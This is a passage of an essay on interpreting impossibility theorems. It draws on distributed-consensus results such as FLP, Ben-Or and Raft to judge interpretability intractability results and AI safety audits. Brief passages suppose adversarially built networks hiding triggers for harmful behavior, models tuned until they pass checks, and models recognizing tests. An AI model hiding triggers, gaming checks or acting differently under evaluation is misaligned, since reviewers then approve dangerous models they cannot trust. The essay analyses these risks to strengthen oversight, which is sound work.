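Dardashti's physics examples have this problem. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists could not simulate particles such as neutrinos on a grid of points, and in the early 1990s others got around the theorem by giving the grid an extra dimension. Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten's 1980 theorem that gravitons cannot be composite particles now has many counterexamples in theories outside its assumptions. Dardashti notes that one could infer from such cases that today's theorems will also be circumvented. That inference would need a list of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes.

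The computer scientist Nancy Lynch came closer to making one. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), she collected every such proof she could find in her field, more than 100 in all. She did not record how many had misled people, so her survey can't be used to calculate a rate either. But she did report that her intuitions about whether a task was possible had been wrong about half the time, which is a reason to distrust confident guesses in either direction before there is a proof.

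The bias matters less for studying how people misread theorems. Even if nine in ten theorems stopped only hopeless projects, the tenth could still show which kinds of assumptions people overlook.

### A theorem that engineers used well

Lynch also helped prove the best-known theorem in that field, and the original goal it ruled out is still out of reach. Suppose several bank computers must either all record a transfer or all cancel it. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one computer might stop without warning. This holds even though they assume that every message arrives intact and exactly once, and that no computer sends false information. Messages can take any length of time and the computers have no shared clock, so none of them can tell whether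 another has crashed or is just slow.

A state of the system is open if it could still lead to either decision. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. If none were, two starting states that differ only in one computer's input would lead to opposite decisions. But if that computer crashed before doing anything, the others could not tell the two states apart, so they would make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

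The next step is to show that the system can stay open forever. Suppose that delivering a certain message always settled the decision, however long it was delayed. Then there would be two states, one event apart, where delivering the message leads to "record" from one and "cancel" from the other. If the event between them happens at a different computer from the one receiving the message, the order of the event and the delivery makes no difference, so the two states can't lead to opposite decisions. If it happens at the same computer, suppose that computer pauses. The others must decide without it in case it has crashed, yet its next steps could still settle the decision either way. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the message can always be delayed until a point where delivering it leaves the system open. With an unlucky sequence of delays, every message can therefore be delivered without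 the system ever reaching a decision.

This is a worst-case result. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explains that it rules out a procedure that copes with every possible crash, but not one that copes with some crashes. Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that such problems might still be solvable in practice. They recommended more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

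Other researchers did both. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, responded to an early version of the theorem with a procedure that uses coin tosses. Suppose there are N computers, of which at most t may crash, and t is less than half of N. In each round, every computer does the following:

- It announces its current choice and waits for N − t announcements.
- If more than N/2 of these agree, it proposes that choice to everyone. Two choices can't both have a majority, so all the proposals in a round are the same.
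- It waits for N − t replies, some of which may contain no proposal. If it receives more than t proposals, it decides. If it receives fewer but at least one, it adopts the proposed choice. If it receives none, it tosses a coin.

When one computer decides, every other computer still running receives at least one of the same proposals, because it misses at most t replies. So they all start the next round with the same choice and decide on it. If nobody decides, the coin tosses will eventually produce agreement. An endless run is still possible, as the theorem requires, but has probability zero. The procedure can be slow, since ten fair coins all match only about once in 512 throws, and the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of computers.

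The change in timing assumptions had more practical influence. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer assumed that messages eventually start arriving within a fixed time, though nobody knows when. Their procedures never produce conflicting decisions, however unreliable the network is, and they reach a decision once it has been reliable for long enough. Tolerating t crashes requires at least 2t + 1 computers. With four computers and two possible crashes, each pair would have to be able to decide without the other, and a slow network could lead the pairs to opposite decisions. The conference DISC (2007) gave the paper a prize for providing engineers with "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". According to DISC's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing*, the impossibility theorem had won the same award, under an earlier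 name, in 2001.

Raft, a widely taught modern procedure described in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014), uses both timing and randomness. One server leads the others. If the others stop hearing from the leader, each waits a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, before standing for election, so two candidates rarely split the vote. A group of five servers keeps working after two crashes. Long delays can leave the group without a leader but cannot make it return a wrong result.

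Several things helped distributed computing researchers interpret their impossibility theorem well. Fischer and colleagues stated the limits of their result themselves, whereas Minsky and Papert added a discouraging judgment about larger networks. Lynch worked on both the theorem and one of the main ways around it. Engineers already had systems that usually worked, so they could see that the theorem did not make the task hopeless.

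Lynch thought impossibility results were useful mainly because they tell researchers when to stop looking for an algorithm and make them state their assumptions. She expected system developers to carry on anyway, often reasonably, because their goals are flexible, but thought a theorem might make a developer "clarify his/her claims about what the system accomplishes". She also recommended alternating between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to do it. Her group once tried to prove that n computers need a shared memory with at least n possible values to take fair turns using a resource. Seeing why the proof kept failing led them to a procedure that needs only about n/2 values.

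Even in this field, people did not read every theorem so carefully. The CAP theorem is, roughly, that a database cannot both answer every request and keep all its answers up to date when a network failure cuts its computers off from one another. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) found that people often take the theorem as proof that databases which allow outdated answers are more available than stricter ones, which is only partly true. Nearly 25 years after Lynch expressed her hope about clearer claims, the engineer Brooker (2014) called it "something of a hopeful dream".

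### Questions for a new result

Five questions would have exposed most of the errors in the table:

- **Is the claim about all inputs or typical ones?** A worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee. Estimating how often a method fails requires evidence about the inputs it will meet.
- **Is it about exact or approximate answers?** Some problems become easy when a small error is acceptable, and others stay hard.
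- **Which unproved hypothesis does it need?** Fischer and colleagues needed none, while many bounds on running time depended on a hypothesis that turned out to be false.
- **Which relaxed goal survives, and is it good enough?** Lynch warned that a problem stated too strongly can be impossible for trivial reasons. The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence has this weakness, because it counts unnecessary caution as failure.
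- **Could training or an adversary produce the hard instances?** Raft's random timers work well against accidental delays, but an attacker who controlled the network could keep disrupting elections. Ben-Or's procedure works even if someone who knows everything about the system chooses the delays.

### Verdict on the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues' theorem about finding the smallest circuit is a worst-case result that assumes only P ≠ NP. Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not help in general. But the theorem does not rule out finding a working circuit that is small enough to study, and Hadad and colleagues sometimes found even the smallest circuit in small trained networks.

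Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces the hard networks. An adversary could build such a network, but would gain little by making auditors study a circuit somewhat larger than necessary. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for circuits, though it is a good reason not to promise the smallest one in every network.

A reviewer should accept a claim that a circuit matches a model on every input only if it comes with a proof for that particular model and a stated range of inputs. Checking such a claim appears to be hard in the worst case, and an adversary has a lot to gain from a hard case, because a single overlooked input could trigger harmful behavior. Training could create a similar problem if developers repeatedly adjusted a model until it passed the check.

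### Verdict on rival explanations

Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 explanations of one small XOR network. This is a count, not a worst-case theorem, and ordinary training produced the network, so the fifth question has a clear answer. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about computational hardness, so a faster algorithm would only list the competing explanations sooner. Approximation makes the problem worse, because the counted circuits made no errors, and a researcher who tolerated some errors would have to accept even more circuits.

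The relaxed goal is to rely only on what the surviving explanations have in common. All 45,543 give the same output for each of the network's four possible inputs, because they all compute XOR. They differ on which neurons do what, so they may also differ on the effects of removing a neuron or training the network further. We don't yet know how serious the problem is in large models.

In current practice, researchers should give this result more weight than the theorem about the smallest circuit. Passing the usual tests is not enough to establish that a model uses one particular algorithm. If a safety decision depends on the mechanism, researchers should look for a rival explanation that passes the same tests and would change the decision.

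### What each error costs

In safety work, overreading can cost people a useful tool, and underreading can lead them to approve a dangerous model. The relative cost depends largely on how good the other safety tests are. Suppose an interpretability audit catches half of all dangerous models, and the other tests catch some fraction independently. An overreader drops the audit. An underreader treats the audit as a guarantee and drops the other tests. Out of 100 dangerous models, the number that get through would be:

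| Share caught by the other tests | Both kinds of test | Other tests only (overreading) | Audit only (underreading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 50 |

Underreading is much worse if the other tests are good, while overreading is worse if they are poor. These numbers are invented, but the second row becomes more realistic as models get better at recognizing tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

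The best argument for worrying more about underreading is that nobody may notice the mistake until it has done harm. When a distributed system fails to reach a decision, its users can see that it has stopped, but a wrongly approved model looks just like a safe one. The mistake also benefits the company seeking approval and researchers who want their methods adopted. Releasing a model may be irreversible, especially if the company publishes its weights, whereas a funder who wrongly abandons a research program can restart it.

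The best argument for worrying more about overreading a negative result is that overreading stops the research that would correct it. Researchers discovered the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders and sampled circuits by continuing to test them. If they had abandoned the methods because of a theorem, they would not have learned how badly the methods fail or where they work. Restarting a field is also slow, as the long neglect of backpropagation shows, and AI is advancing so fast that even a two-year delay could make the tools arrive too late. Rejecting interpretability would not necessarily make companies more cautious either, since they might release the same models with fewer checks.

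Both arguments are good, but they apply to different decisions. A funder choosing research projects should worry more about overreading an intractability result, because a failed project costs a limited amount and its results can correct the mistake. A reviewer deciding whether to release a powerful model should worry more about underreading one. The reviewer can follow the designers of distributed systems, who let a procedure stall in bad conditions so that it never returns a wrong answer. An audit could likewise return "undecided", which would not count as a pass. Some safe models will then have to wait, and companies will press reviewers to make exceptions.
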